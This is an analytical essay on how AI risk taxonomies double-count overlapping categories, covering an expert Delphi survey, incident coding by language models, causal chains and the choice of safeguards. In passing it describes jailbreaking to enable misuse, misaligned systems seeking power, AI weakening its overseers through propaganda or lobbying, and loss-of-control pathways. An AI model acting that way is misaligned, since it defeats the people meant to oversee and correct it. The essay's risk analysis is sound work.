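Adding the fractions for two remedies can instead overstate their combined savings. A company selling a more robust agent and a company that trains staff to check invoices could each truthfully promise to save the firm $300,000 a year, but if the firm bought both, it would still save only $300,000. If it bought the robust agent and fixed the software flaw instead, it would save the full $400,000. The fractions alone aren't enough to tell these two plans apart, because the total savings depend on which losses both remedies in a plan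 would prevent.

### A survey of 24 overlapping risks

The same problem arises in a recent survey, with much higher stakes. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to judge how much harm each of the MIT repository's 24 subdomains might do by 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the others' ratings and reasons. The rounds were in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three.

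The experts rated severity only for subdomains in which they said they had expertise, so the number of experts per subdomain ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each subdomain, each expert distributed 100 percentage points across five severity levels, once for a "business as usual" scenario without additional measures against AI risks, and once for a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario in which organisations and governments make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The experts also rated who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for addressing it.

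The severity scale covers ten kinds of harm. Three of them are enough to show how it works.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
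| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

On this scale, the invoice firm's true loss of $400,000 is minor, while the double-counted $1.1 million would be substantial. The scale has a gap between $10 billion and $100 billion because pilot testing led the team to raise the threshold for a catastrophic financial loss. Some AI-related risks, such as cybercrime, already cost more than $10 billion a year.

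MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the survey with the University of Queensland, instructed experts to use the highest level when a risk could do several kinds of harm. This is a sensible precaution against double counting within a single risk. An expert who imagines a cyberattack that kills people and destroys property rates it by the worse harm instead of adding the two together.

The table below gives the five risks with the highest average severity. The ranges in brackets are 95 percent confidence intervals.

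| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% |

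Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. With mitigations, five remained above 10 percent: dangerous capabilities; weapons and cyberattacks; power centralization; environmental harm, at 12 percent; and inequality and unemployment, at 11 percent. All 24 still had at least a 5 percent chance.

None of the five risks in the table is simply a harm the way lost privacy or environmental damage is. Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics are mechanisms, and either can cause a catastrophe only through something else, quite possibly another risk in the table.

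The percentages are averages of the experts' beliefs, and Saeri and colleagues warn that they are not calibrated frequencies. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and experts in a field often give higher probabilities for extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records. The 10 percent line is only a convenient reference point, and small changes to the scale's wording could move some risks across it. These limitations don't affect the arithmetic of overlap, which would be the same if every figure were ten times smaller.

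### Where the survey's categories overlap

The two risks with the highest chance of catastrophe also overlap most clearly. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to do damage. "Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from what AI systems can do, whether through misuse, misalignment or accident. In a footnote, Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon "plausibly belongs in both".

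The study's supplementary material says instead that the taxonomy's designers meant the categories to be mutually exclusive, and that this was important because the experts had to rate clearly distinct risks. The footnote is more accurate. The repository's rule of one category per risk kept its coders from counting any entry twice, but it didn't make the categories themselves exclusive. The Delphi experts had to imagine what might go wrong under each heading rather than sort entries, and nothing prevented them from imagining the same bioweapon under two headings.

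The survey's description of misalignment mentions AI systems that use dangerous capabilities to seek power, and its description of competitive dynamics mentions the release of unsafe systems. An expert might fear that a race between developers will lead to the release of a misaligned system that is good at hacking, and could reasonably count that one scenario three times, under competitive dynamics, misalignment and dangerous capabilities.

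### The chance of at least one catastrophe

The study gives each of 18 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, but it doesn't estimate the chance that at least one of them will. Saeri and colleagues state that they did not assess the joint probability and that catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated. MIT Sloan's press release for the study, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), also warns against combining the figures into one, because the categories overlap and the scenarios behind them may interact.

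The chance of at least one catastrophe from the top two categories, dangerous capabilities (21.5 percent) and weapons and cyberattacks (21 percent), depends on how much they overlap. If every catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks were also a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities, the chance would be 21.5 percent, the larger of the two figures. If the two were independent, the chance of avoiding both would be 0.785 × 0.79, or 62 percent, which leaves a 38 percent chance of at least one. If they could never happen together, the chance would be the sum, 42.5 percent.

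With 18 risks, the range is much wider. Complete overlap still gives 21.5 percent. If the risks are independent and each has a 10 percent chance, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.9^18, or about 15 percent, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 85 percent. Using the published figures for the top five risks and 10 percent for the other 13 raises this to about 91 percent. Adding the probabilities gives at least 180 percent, or about 220 percent with the published figures, which is impossible for a probability.

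The figure implied by the experts' answers is probably somewhere between 21.5 and 85 percent. Complete overlap is implausible, since catastrophic environmental damage from data centres would have little to do with bioweapons. Independence is also implausible, because a race between developers or weak regulation would make many of the other catastrophes more likely at the same time. Where the figure falls between the two can't be worked out from the averages. They come from different groups of people, such as 120 experts for dangerous capabilities and 84 for weapons and cyberattacks, so they may not describe any one person's beliefs.

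Like the firm's 275 percent, the sum of 220 percent has a legitimate meaning. It is the expected number of categories, out of the 18, in which a catastrophe will occur, which is a little over two. It isn't the expected number of catastrophes, since a single pandemic from an AI-designed virus could count in three categories. A sum over 100 percent also doesn't prove that the categories overlap, because two separate catastrophes could both happen within five years.

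The effects of mitigation can't simply be added together either. The experts estimated that pragmatic mitigations would lower the chance of catastrophe by about 10 percentage points for dangerous capabilities, 10 for competitive dynamics, 9 for weapons and cyberattacks and 8 for misalignment, a total of 37 points. But if they had the same few catastrophes in mind each time, preventing one of them would lower the estimates for several risks at once, just as a robust agent and an attentive employee would each save the firm the same $300,000.

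The researchers could have avoided this guesswork by also asking each expert for the probability of an AI catastrophe of any kind. That answer would have needed no correction for overlap, and comparing it with the 24 separate answers would have shown roughly how much overlap the experts assumed.

Nobody involved in the study adds the percentages, but the headline finding is a count of risk areas. In the press release, Neil Thompson, the director of MIT FutureTech, calls it "incredibly worrisome" that experts see a 10 percent chance of catastrophe in so many areas. That number depends on how the taxonomy divides the risks. If it had merged dangerous capabilities with weapons and cyberattacks, the same fears would have counted as 17 areas out of 23, and if it had separated cyberattacks from bioweapons, there might have been 19 out of 25. A 21.5 percent chance of catastrophe from a single area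 would be alarming whatever the count.

### Overlap in rankings

Overlap between categories is a problem for ranking risks as well as for adding them, because it makes little sense to compare a category with another that contains many of the same events. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Priority Risk View*, a website for exploring the survey's results, ranks the 24 subdomains by their chance of catastrophe. Dangerous capabilities comes first, partly because it is defined so broadly that it includes much of what people fear from weapons, cyberattacks and misalignment. A category that contains other categories can hardly rank below them. Its lead over weapons and cyberattacks is also only half a percentage point, far less than the uncertainty in either figure.

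The website can also show an average for each of the seven domains. These averages have a similar weakness, because a fear that appears under two subdomains of the same domain gets twice the weight.

Overlap can also lower a risk's ranking, because experts with the same concern may split their choices between two categories. Each expert, whatever their field, could choose up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 percent of experts, followed by power centralization with 23.5 percent, disinformation and influence with 22.1 percent, and loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities with 21.6 percent each. Disinformation is a misuse event, and the loss of a shared reality is one of the harms it can cause. An expert worried about propaganda could choose the cause, the harm or both.

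If the list had combined disinformation and loss of consensus reality into one entry, between 22.1 and 43.7 percent of experts would have chosen it, depending on how many had chosen both. With the other entries unchanged, the combined entry would have ranked first unless nearly four in five of the experts who chose loss of consensus reality had also chosen disinformation. We can't tell from the experts' choices whether propaganda or weapons worries them more, because the list gave propaganda two entries. Morgan and colleagues warn that the choice of categories can change a ranking, and that applies here too, where the list separates a cause from its effect.

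### One label per incident

Giving each incident a single label prevents double counting. The MIT AI Incident Tracker does this, but it undercounts categories when an incident fits more than one. The tracker is based on the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm or near-harm from AI. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the tracker now covers 1,600 incidents.

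Language models classify the incidents. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) described an early version of the system, which ran Anthropic's model Claude twice on each incident. In the first run, Claude summarised the reports, identified the harms, assigned a domain and subdomain, and answered the repository's three causal questions. In the second, it rated the severity of each kind of harm. An incident can therefore have several harms but only one subdomain.

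If the invoice firm used single-label coding, its total would be right, with 40 labels for 40 losses, but the breakdown would depend on the coder. A coder who thought fraud was the main point would label all 40 payments as fraud, leaving no record of weak robustness. A coder who strictly followed the repository's wording, under which fraud means using AI to cheat, might label 30 payments as weak robustness and 10 as security flaws. Neither coder would record overreliance, although an attentive employee would have prevented three quarters of the losses.

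Single labels also tie the categories' shares together, because the shares must add up to 100 percent. If a database with two categories receives 100 reports of fraud and 100 of weak robustness in one year, then 300 of fraud and 100 of weak robustness in the next, the share for weak robustness falls from 50 to 25 percent, even though the number of those reports has not changed. With more than two categories, a rise in one category's share lowers the combined share of the rest, though not necessarily the share of each.

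Something like this may have happened in the tracker. In an earlier version of its figures, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* put 35 percent of all incidents under malicious actors and 22 percent under AI system safety, failures and limitations. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation accounted for 329 of the 426 incidents under malicious actors. For 2025 alone, the share for malicious actors was 57 percent, and the other six domains together made up 43 percent, compared with 65 percent in the full dataset. These shares don't show that system failures are becoming less of a problem, because they would look the same if failures had held steady or even increased while fraud grew faster. Incident counts would be a better guide, although a count for weak robustness would still leave out cases in which a system was deceived but the incident was classified as fraud.

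There may be few such cases, though the number is unclear. The most common purpose of the AI systems in the tracker is generating deepfake videos, which are realistic fakes of real people. In a typical deepfake scam, the AI system works as the criminal intends and deceives a person. "Fraud" is a good label for this, and it isn't a robustness failure unless one blames the system for not refusing to make the fake. A single label loses more information when criminals deceive an AI system, as they do at the invoice firm. Such cases could become more common as companies give AI agents control over payments.

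Causes far removed from the harm are likely to be undercounted most. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's tracker shows no more than three incidents in any year between 2015 and 2025 for the whole socioeconomic and environmental domain, which includes competitive dynamics and governance failure. The Delphi experts gave competitive dynamics one of the highest severity ratings, yet it barely appears in the incident data. One explanation is that the experts are thinking about the future, while the database records the past. Another is that journalists rarely report slow changes, such as rising inequality, as "incidents". But the one-label rule could also contribute. If a company rushes out a faulty product to beat a rival, a coder who can choose only one label will probably choose the fault.

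The incident data also depend on voluntary reports, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative advises treating trends in the data as indicative only. A rise in fraud reports, for example, could partly reflect greater public interest in deepfakes.

### Testing the coding

For single labels to be useful, different coders should at least choose the same one. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared eight language models with two experts on 10 incidents. The sample had one incident from each of the seven domains and a second from each of the three most common. The experts first classified the incidents independently, which showed how often they agreed. They then discussed their differences and reached a consensus answer for each incident, which the researchers used to judge the models.

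On the causal questions, every model agreed with the consensus more often than the experts had agreed with each other. On the seven domains, most models did about as well as the experts. On the 24 subdomains, the models that did worse than the experts fell short by about one incident, which is too small a difference to mean much in a sample of 10.

Rating the severity of harm was hard even for people. The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. It equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The two experts scored only 0.31 on severity. They scored 0.56 on the risk levels in the EU's AI Act, but four of the eight models agreed with the consensus on those levels less than expected by chance.

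The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two strongest models in the test, study the models' mistakes on the AI Act levels and suggest clearer instructions. With those instructions, Opus 4.6 matched or beat the experts' level of agreement on all five classifications. It was also the most consistent model, giving the same answer on repeated runs 94 percent of the time on average, compared with 69 percent for the least consistent. The researchers tested the new instructions on the same 10 incidents they had used to write them, which makes the improvement less impressive. They plan to repeat the study with more incidents and set some aside for checking.

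The pilot is decent early evidence that a good language model can choose a category about as reliably as a person, but it doesn't test whether one category is enough. Both the experts and the models had to choose a single answer, so if an incident involved fraud and weak robustness equally, two experts could disagree without either being wrong. If they then agreed on "fraud", a model that also answered "fraud" would be scored as fully correct, even though both answers left out the robustness failure.

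As a possible remedy, the researchers suggest having the model score how relevant every category is to each incident. The invoice firm's 30 approved forgeries could then score highly for fraud, weak robustness and overreliance at once. The scores would overlap just as the firm's 110 tags do, so anyone who wanted to know the number of incidents would need to count them directly.

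## Causal chains that a list leaves out

Scoring every category for relevance would show that weak robustness and overreliance both apply to the 30 forgeries the invoice firm approved, but not that the criminals needed both failures. Suppose the firm's rules had instead let either the agent or the employee release a payment alone. The same two categories could apply to the same 30 payments, but a more robust agent would not prevent any of the losses, because the employee would still approve every forgery.

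The Delphi survey has a similar gap. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have imagined different causal pathways to the same level of harm. Two experts could both give dangerous capabilities a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, even if one was thinking of terrorists and the other of a misaligned system.

### Five kinds of link

A flat scheme omits the order in which events happen. People who want a chatbot to write phishing emails often have to jailbreak it first, meaning they get around its safeguards. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, classes jailbreaking as an attack on the AI system and notes that such attacks are often used to enable misuse. A list with separate entries for attacks and misuse doesn't show this connection.

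Joint causes produce a harm only in combination. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) coded 499 reported incidents, some involving false AI-generated information in court. In those cases the system made something up and the user failed to check it, and Li and colleagues judge that the harm required both failures. They warn that incident reports rarely prove causation, but the causal link is fairly clear here because a careful check would have kept the false information out of court.

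Two causes are alternatives when either one is enough to produce the harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples that could both end in a blackout. An AI system could help a hacker attack critical infrastructure, or an AI agent running the power grid could overload a line without knowing that the line needed maintenance. Preventing one would leave the other possible.

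A common cause makes several failures likely at the same time. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that failures may become correlated if essential institutions depend on the same models. This can also happen inside one company. Suppose the invoice firm has a second AI agent check the first, and each misses one forgery in ten. If their mistakes are independent, only one forgery in a hundred gets past both. If both agents run on the same model and have the same blind spots, as many as one in ten could get past both, the same rate as with one agent.

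In a feedback loop, an effect strengthens its own cause. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) warns that AI systems that adapt to one another can produce dangerous feedback loops. Simpler trading algorithms produced such a loop in the crash of 6 May 2010, which Chin uses as a precedent for AI. One large sell order led high-frequency algorithms to sell too, which pushed prices down and led to more selling. In less than half an hour, the crash erased almost $1 trillion in market value and share prices rebounded.

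### Six risks as pathways

Some researchers have tried to include these causal links. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), for instance, sorts the risks of human-AI teams into six clusters and then adds a model of how they interact, because the failures rarely occur in isolation. Chin goes further by writing out a separate sequence for each of six catastrophic risks.

| Risk | Hazard | Event | Consequence |
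|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | A model that could help to make them | Release of a dangerous agent | Mass injury and death |
| Cyberattacks | A model that can attack computer systems | A cyberattack | Damaged infrastructure, disrupted supply chains, conflict between countries |
| Sudden loss of control | A superintelligent AI | The AI creates bioweapons and builds drones | Human extinction |
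| Gradual loss of control | AI systems with general capabilities | AI displaces human labour | People lose their autonomy |
| Environmental risk | Energy-intensive data centres | Growing use of carbon-intensive energy | Environmental harm |
| Geopolitical risk | Unstable relations between countries | Almost any trigger | War |

Chin also draws each risk as a flowchart with more steps. The one for gradual loss of control follows a scenario by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues. It starts with AI systems that are good at many tasks, which most people would welcome. Because the systems are useful, businesses and governments adopt them widely. The systems then take over people's jobs, and people without those jobs can no longer afford basic necessities.

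In the MIT repository, the lost jobs would fall under subdomain 6.2 (inequality and employment) and the lost autonomy under 5.2 (human agency), with nothing to connect them. Chin's version connects them and shows where people could intervene. Few would want to prevent the first step, because capable AI is valuable, so Chin focuses on intervening later, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people's needs are met.

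The last step in Chin's pathway is the weakest. The flowchart ends in poverty, but the short version in the table ends in a loss of autonomy, which is a different harm. Unemployed people can still vote, and a government could tax the companies that profit from AI and support everyone else. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each arrow in such a sequence needs its own evidence. In their own pathway to permanent disempowerment, people hand over important decisions to AI and gradually lose influence, but the loss becomes permanent only when they no longer have a realistic way to reverse it. Chin's pathway lacks that final step. Evidence that AI displaces workers would support the middle of Chin's pathway but would do little to show whether people could recover.

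Chin's labels for this risk are also inconsistent. Chin lists its order as "variable" in the detailed discussion but as "first-order", meaning a direct effect of AI, in the summary table. By Chin's definition, an unintended consequence of mass unemployment is a second-order effect, so losing autonomy because of unemployment should be one too. Although Chin describes gradual loss of control as non-linear and driven by many agents, the flowchart's steps run in one direction. Each of the six pathways covers only one scenario and gives no probabilities. The pathways also remain separate, even though Chin notes that real risks can trigger each other.

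### Mechanisms from recorded incidents

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) analysed more than 200 past incidents from the AI Incident Database. For each, they traced the "chain of harm", the series of events between an AI system's deployment and the harm. They counted a case as AI harm only if the system's behaviour was directly linked to the damage. Hoffmann, a CSET researcher, looked for recurring patterns in these chains and found six mechanisms of harm.

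| Mechanism | Intentional? | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | Yes | Developers build a system to do harm | Apps that make fake nude images of real people |
| Misuse | Yes | Users do harm with a system that was meant for something else | Forum users imitating celebrities' voices to spread hate |
| Attacks on AI systems | Yes | Attackers exploit a system's weaknesses | Jailbreaking a chatbot |
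| AI failures | No | A system makes errors, breaks down or is biased | An Arkansas algorithm that miscalculated disabled people's hours of home care |
| Failures of human oversight | No | People don't catch or overrule a system's mistakes | Drivers who trust a car's autopilot too much |
| Integration harm | No | A working system does damage in its setting | Gunshot detectors in Chicago that sent police on so many calls that they reached emergencies later |

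The original cases were not a random sample, and the database had grown by over 50 percent since the work began in 2023. Hoffmann therefore tested the six mechanisms on 200 randomly chosen incidents, assigning more than one to an incident where necessary. AI failures were by far the most common mechanism, with 89 incidents. In another 48, someone clearly meant to do harm, but it was unclear from the reports whether they had misused an ordinary system or used one built to cause it.

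The MIT tracker uses the same database, but the earlier version of its figures showed malicious actors well ahead of system failures. Both studies can be right, partly because Hoffmann counts biased output as an AI failure, while the MIT list puts discrimination in a separate domain.

One of Hoffmann's cases closely resembles the invoice fraud. Immigrants to the UK took an English exam to prove that they spoke the language, and the testing company used voice recognition to find people who had paid someone else to sit it for them. The software flagged 97 percent of the recordings as suspicious. Two staff members had to agree before a result became invalid. They should have been suspicious of such an absurdly high figure, but they still rejected more than half of the flagged tests. The British government then cancelled visas and began deportations. The harm to these test-takers depended on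 both the software's mistakes and the reviewers' later failure to stop them.

The list of six mechanisms doesn't preserve this sequence. Hoffmann reports a total for each mechanism, so readers can't tell how many of the 89 AI failures also involved poor oversight, or which came first. Hoffmann traces the chains in individual incidents, but the totals are another flat scheme, this time of mechanisms only.

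### Whether causes and harms are different kinds of thing

A defender of mixed lists could object that separating causes from harms makes no sense, because the same item can be either. Li and colleagues treat misinformation as a category of harm, with 84 cases. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post Whittlestone co-wrote, treats it as a cause. Language models make false information cheaper to produce, people stop trusting what they read online, and countries then find it harder to coordinate their response to a crisis.

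Unemployment works the same way. It harms the people who lose their jobs, and Chin notes that mass unemployment could also lead to political instability. Whittlestone's essay *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk* considers a more drastic result, in which AI does almost all work and people have very little control over the resources they need to survive.

On this view, "cause" and "harm" are roles, like "buyer" and "seller". A shop is both, because it buys from its wholesaler and sells to its customers. If misinformation and unemployment are likewise both causes and harms, a list that puts them side by side has not confused two kinds of thing.

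An item's role in a causal chain is clear once an analyst chooses an event of interest. If the event is a patient stopping a drug, a chatbot's false advice is a cause and the resulting illness is a consequence. If the event is the chatbot giving that advice, the flaws in its training data are a cause and the patient's decision to stop the drug is a consequence. A hospital and a chatbot company might choose different events and so correctly sort the same items differently.

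Chin's admission that choosing a hazard is partly subjective doesn't undermine this answer. Releasing an AI-designed virus requires a capable model, a person who wants to use it and a laboratory. Analysts may disagree about which of these to call the hazard, but not about whether they come before the release.

The comparison with buyers and sellers is also imperfect, because whether something is a harm doesn't depend only on its place in a causal chain. Unemployment that causes unrest is still bad for the unemployed, so it is both a harm and a cause. Weak robustness, by contrast, leaves nobody worse off until something else happens. The objection makes the important point that many harms are also causes, but it doesn't show that every cause is also a harm.

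### Slow harms and loops

An event of interest is harder to choose when harm builds up continuously. Chin lists growing use of carbon-intensive energy as the event in the environmental pathway, but concedes that no single event triggers the harm. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's systemic environmental risks, predicts that much of the damage will come through indirect channels and feedback loops rather than directly from the resources AI uses, which would make it hard to attribute. An analyst could pick a threshold, such as the year when data centres' emissions pass a certain level, but it wouldn't mark a distinct event.

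Incident data miss these harms almost entirely. Hoffmann leaves out the effects of AI's energy use, of overreliance on AI in education and of AI companions on human relationships, because they rarely occur as separate incidents. Li and colleagues have the same difficulty capturing the declining value of human creativity, and one of their two sources defines an incident as a "sudden" event.

But a slow harm can still have a clear order. Chin's example is the damage to the ozone layer from chemicals in refrigerators and air conditioners. The damage has no exact date, but the chemicals came before the thinning of the ozone layer, which came before the extra cases of skin cancer. Knowing this order was enough for governments to agree in 1987 to phase the chemicals out. For slow harms, the analyst can choose a condition, such as a thinner ozone layer, instead of an event.

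Loops are a more serious problem because each step comes both before and after the others. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay by a former risk modeller at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes loss of control over AI as an unfolding process, often a vicious cycle, rather than a single decisive moment. For example, a company that automates its AI research has fewer employees who might notice a problem or blow the whistle. With less scrutiny, it could more easily automate further. AI systems could also weaken the people and institutions meant to control them, for instance through propaganda or lobbying, which would leave them freer to do it again.

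Dating the events puts them in some order. For example, automation in January might reduce scrutiny in March, which allows more automation in June. But weak scrutiny is then both an effect and a cause of automation in the same chain. An analyst who wants to give it one role has to cut the loop somewhere, and the choice of where is largely arbitrary. Naming an event doesn't solve this problem, so engineers have other methods for such loops.

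### Harm without a culprit

In Chin's geopolitical pathway, countries race to develop AI, their relations worsen, and a minor incident then escalates into war. The event could be almost any such incident, so knowing which one it was would explain very little.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, proposed a "structural perspective" for such cases. People usually divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. They thought this division drew attention to the last step in a causal chain, either the person who misused the system or the system that malfunctioned. Taking a structural perspective means examining the earlier incentives and surroundings that made that step likely. After an avalanche, for example, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set off the snow.

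The interlocking timetables of Europe's railways before the First World War forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. This may have helped to start the war and widen it, although historians still debate how much. The trains worked as intended, and nobody misused them. AI could have a similar effect if it helped countries to find each other's nuclear submarines. A government that feared losing its ability to retaliate might escalate first in a crisis, and the resulting war might not involve any AI systems.

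Epidemiologists use attributable fractions to measure how much of a harm would be prevented by removing a cause, and these fractions show why such cases are hard to see in a list of culprits. Suppose ten companies are racing to build an AI system, and any one of them would release an unsafe version if the other nine held back. Making one company more careful would prevent nothing, so each company's fraction is zero. The ten fractions therefore add up to zero, even though one of the companies will certainly release the system. If ending the race would prevent the release, the race has a fraction of 100 percent. The same could apply to AI agents, since *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) points out that agents that are each aligned can still take part in harmful collective behaviour.

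Shah and colleagues build this test into their definition. They define structural risks as harms from interactions between several people, organisations or AI systems, where changing one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have prevented the harm. The example of the ten companies meets this definition, but it is less clear that Zwetsloot and Dafoe's best-known example does.

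In 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed someone. Commentators first blamed its vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they worried that frequent braking would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the project. Someone classifying the crash from the early reports would probably have filed it under weak robustness.

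Leaving the brake on would have prevented this crash, so the crash isn't structural under Shah and colleagues' definition. Zwetsloot and Dafoe would answer that the same pressures could lead other engineers to make similar compromises. Both positions are reasonable because they concern different events. The engineers' decision explains this crash, and the commercial pressure helps explain why similar crashes are likely.

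Whittlestone's post avoids the dispute by treating structure as a way of looking at any risk, not as a category. The Uber crash can then be partly an accident and partly the result of bad incentives, and it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. Whittlestone's co-author later went further in the comments, calling the idea a mostly unnecessary and confusing abstraction. The co-author wrote that things go wrong because of bad intentions, incompetence or incentives, and often because of all three.

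Blame is a poor guide to which of these matters most. In a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah, the lead author of the 2025 paper, wrote that "structural" suggests to him that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. But each of the ten racing companies would be wrong to release an unsafe system, even though stopping any one of them would change nothing.

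## Effects on the choice of safeguards

A safeguard prevents harm by breaking a causal chain, so people who use a list of risks that doesn't show these chains to choose safeguards may intervene at the wrong point. They might also judge a category's importance by its number of entries, or not know who should deal with a category named after a harm. They might count one safeguard several times or overlook a cause that several categories share.

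### Treating counts as priorities

Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators use their Causal Taxonomy to design interventions. In their example, training requirements address the 37 percent of risks that come from human decisions (38 percent elsewhere in the paper), and technical standards address the 42 percent that come from AI systems.

These percentages are shares of the entries in documents and don't measure harm. If five more organisations published lists that included biased hiring software, the share for AI systems would probably rise even if discrimination had not increased. Competitive dynamics makes up only 1 percent of the entries, so a regulator who set budgets by share would give it almost no money, even though the Delphi experts rated it among the most severe risks.

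Slattery and colleagues are more careful when they discuss how few of the listed risks arise before deployment. They add that the right balance would depend on evidence about frequency and severity, which their review doesn't cover. The same caution applies to the shares of risks attributed to humans and to AI systems.

The suggested remedies don't fit the categories well. Training helps people who make mistakes, but it does little about people who get the result they wanted, such as the criminals who forge invoices. Nearly half of the risks from human decisions involve people who act intentionally after deployment. A mistake by an AI system doesn't always call for a technical standard. The invoice firm's agent accepts 30 forgeries, and an employee trained to read invoices properly would stop all of them. Slattery and colleagues note that many "AI risks" require human intervention during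 design, development or governance.

Counts are more useful for finding neglected topics than for setting budgets. Only 7 percent of the documents cover multi-agent risks, and 3 percent cover AI welfare. A budget based on these figures would give both topics little money, but a researcher could reasonably take them as a reason to study both more.

### Who is responsible for a harm

When a risk is described by its mechanism, it often seems clear who should address it and how. If a payment agent is easy to deceive, for example, its developer can train it on forged invoices. It is less clear who should address a harm such as "inequality". If this were a general problem, experts would find it harder to say who is responsible for harms than for mechanisms.

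In the Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues asked experts to rate how responsible seven kinds of actor were for addressing each risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). They defined responsibility as a combination of obligation (who should lead), capability (who has the skills and resources) and causal influence (who contributes to the harm).

Developers of general-purpose AI got median ratings for responsibility of 4 or 5 for nearly all of the 24 risks, and governments, regulators and standards bodies got 4 or 5 for most of them. Members of the public and others whom AI affects indirectly got only 2 or 3 for most risks, although experts considered them and AI users the most vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues compare this to aviation, where the public is most vulnerable to safety failures but engineers, manufacturers and regulators are responsible for preventing them.

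These ratings mostly contradict the idea that no one is responsible for harms. Seven of the 24 subdomains are harms, so if "nearly all" risks were rated high, most of the harms must have been too. Harms may still differ somewhat from other risks, because the experts agreed most about developers' responsibility for system safety and malicious use, which are largely mechanisms and misuse events.

However, such uniform ratings don't help much with choosing a safeguard. A developer who learns that it is responsible for inequality still doesn't know what to change. The study also asked for a single overall rating, although obligation, capability and causal influence can belong to different parties. In the invoice fraud, the criminals have the most causal influence, the agent's developer is best able to make the agent robust, and the firm is arguably obliged to protect its own money.

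The experts' written comments on discrimination show how far apart their answers could be. One wanted to hold users more responsible than developers of general-purpose AI, arguing that if knife manufacturers were responsible for knife crime, they would eventually make only blunt knives. The same expert couldn't see how infrastructure providers, such as cloud companies, could be responsible for anything without giving up on privacy. Another expert thought these providers were highly responsible, because many developers just turn on the platform's bias detection and trust it to work.

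The two experts seem to have had different causal chains in mind. Separate entries for users who set out to discriminate and bias detectors that don't work might have removed some of the disagreement, but probably not all of it. Saeri and colleagues think that disagreement about responsibility is largely about values, such as how much weight to give to distant causes.

Some mechanisms lack an owner who can fix them. Under competitive dynamics, a developer that slows down to invest in safety bears the burden alone, while everybody shares the benefit. The natural owner of governance failure is the government that is failing. Some harms, however, have familiar remedies. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a web summary of the study, suggests competition policy and labour protections for problems that guardrails on AI models may not solve alone.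 Knowing whether a category is a cause or a harm therefore doesn't reliably show whether anybody can address it.

### One safeguard under several headings

Slattery and colleagues suggest that organisations can demonstrate due diligence by documenting how they address each relevant subdomain. Suppose the invoice firm does this. It writes under fraud that an employee approves every payment, under weak robustness that an employee will catch the agent's mistakes, and under security that no money leaves without an employee's approval.

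An auditor would see three risks, each with a safeguard, but the firm has only one safeguard, and it fails in all 40 cases.

The opposite mistake is to undervalue a safeguard whose benefits are spread across several risk categories. Saeri and colleagues point out that a single AI model can enable cyberattacks, generate disinformation and speed up weapons development, so a safeguard on the model itself, such as filtering its inputs, can reduce many risks.

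Suppose criminals also trick the firm's agent into revealing suppliers' bank details, which costs the firm another $80,000 a year. A more robust agent would prevent both this loss and the 30 fraudulent payments, but it would cost $350,000 a year. The manager in charge of fraud would reject it because it would save only $300,000 in fraud losses, and the manager in charge of privacy would reject it because it would save only $80,000 in privacy losses. The firm would therefore keep its current agent, even though the new one would leave it $30,000 a year better off.

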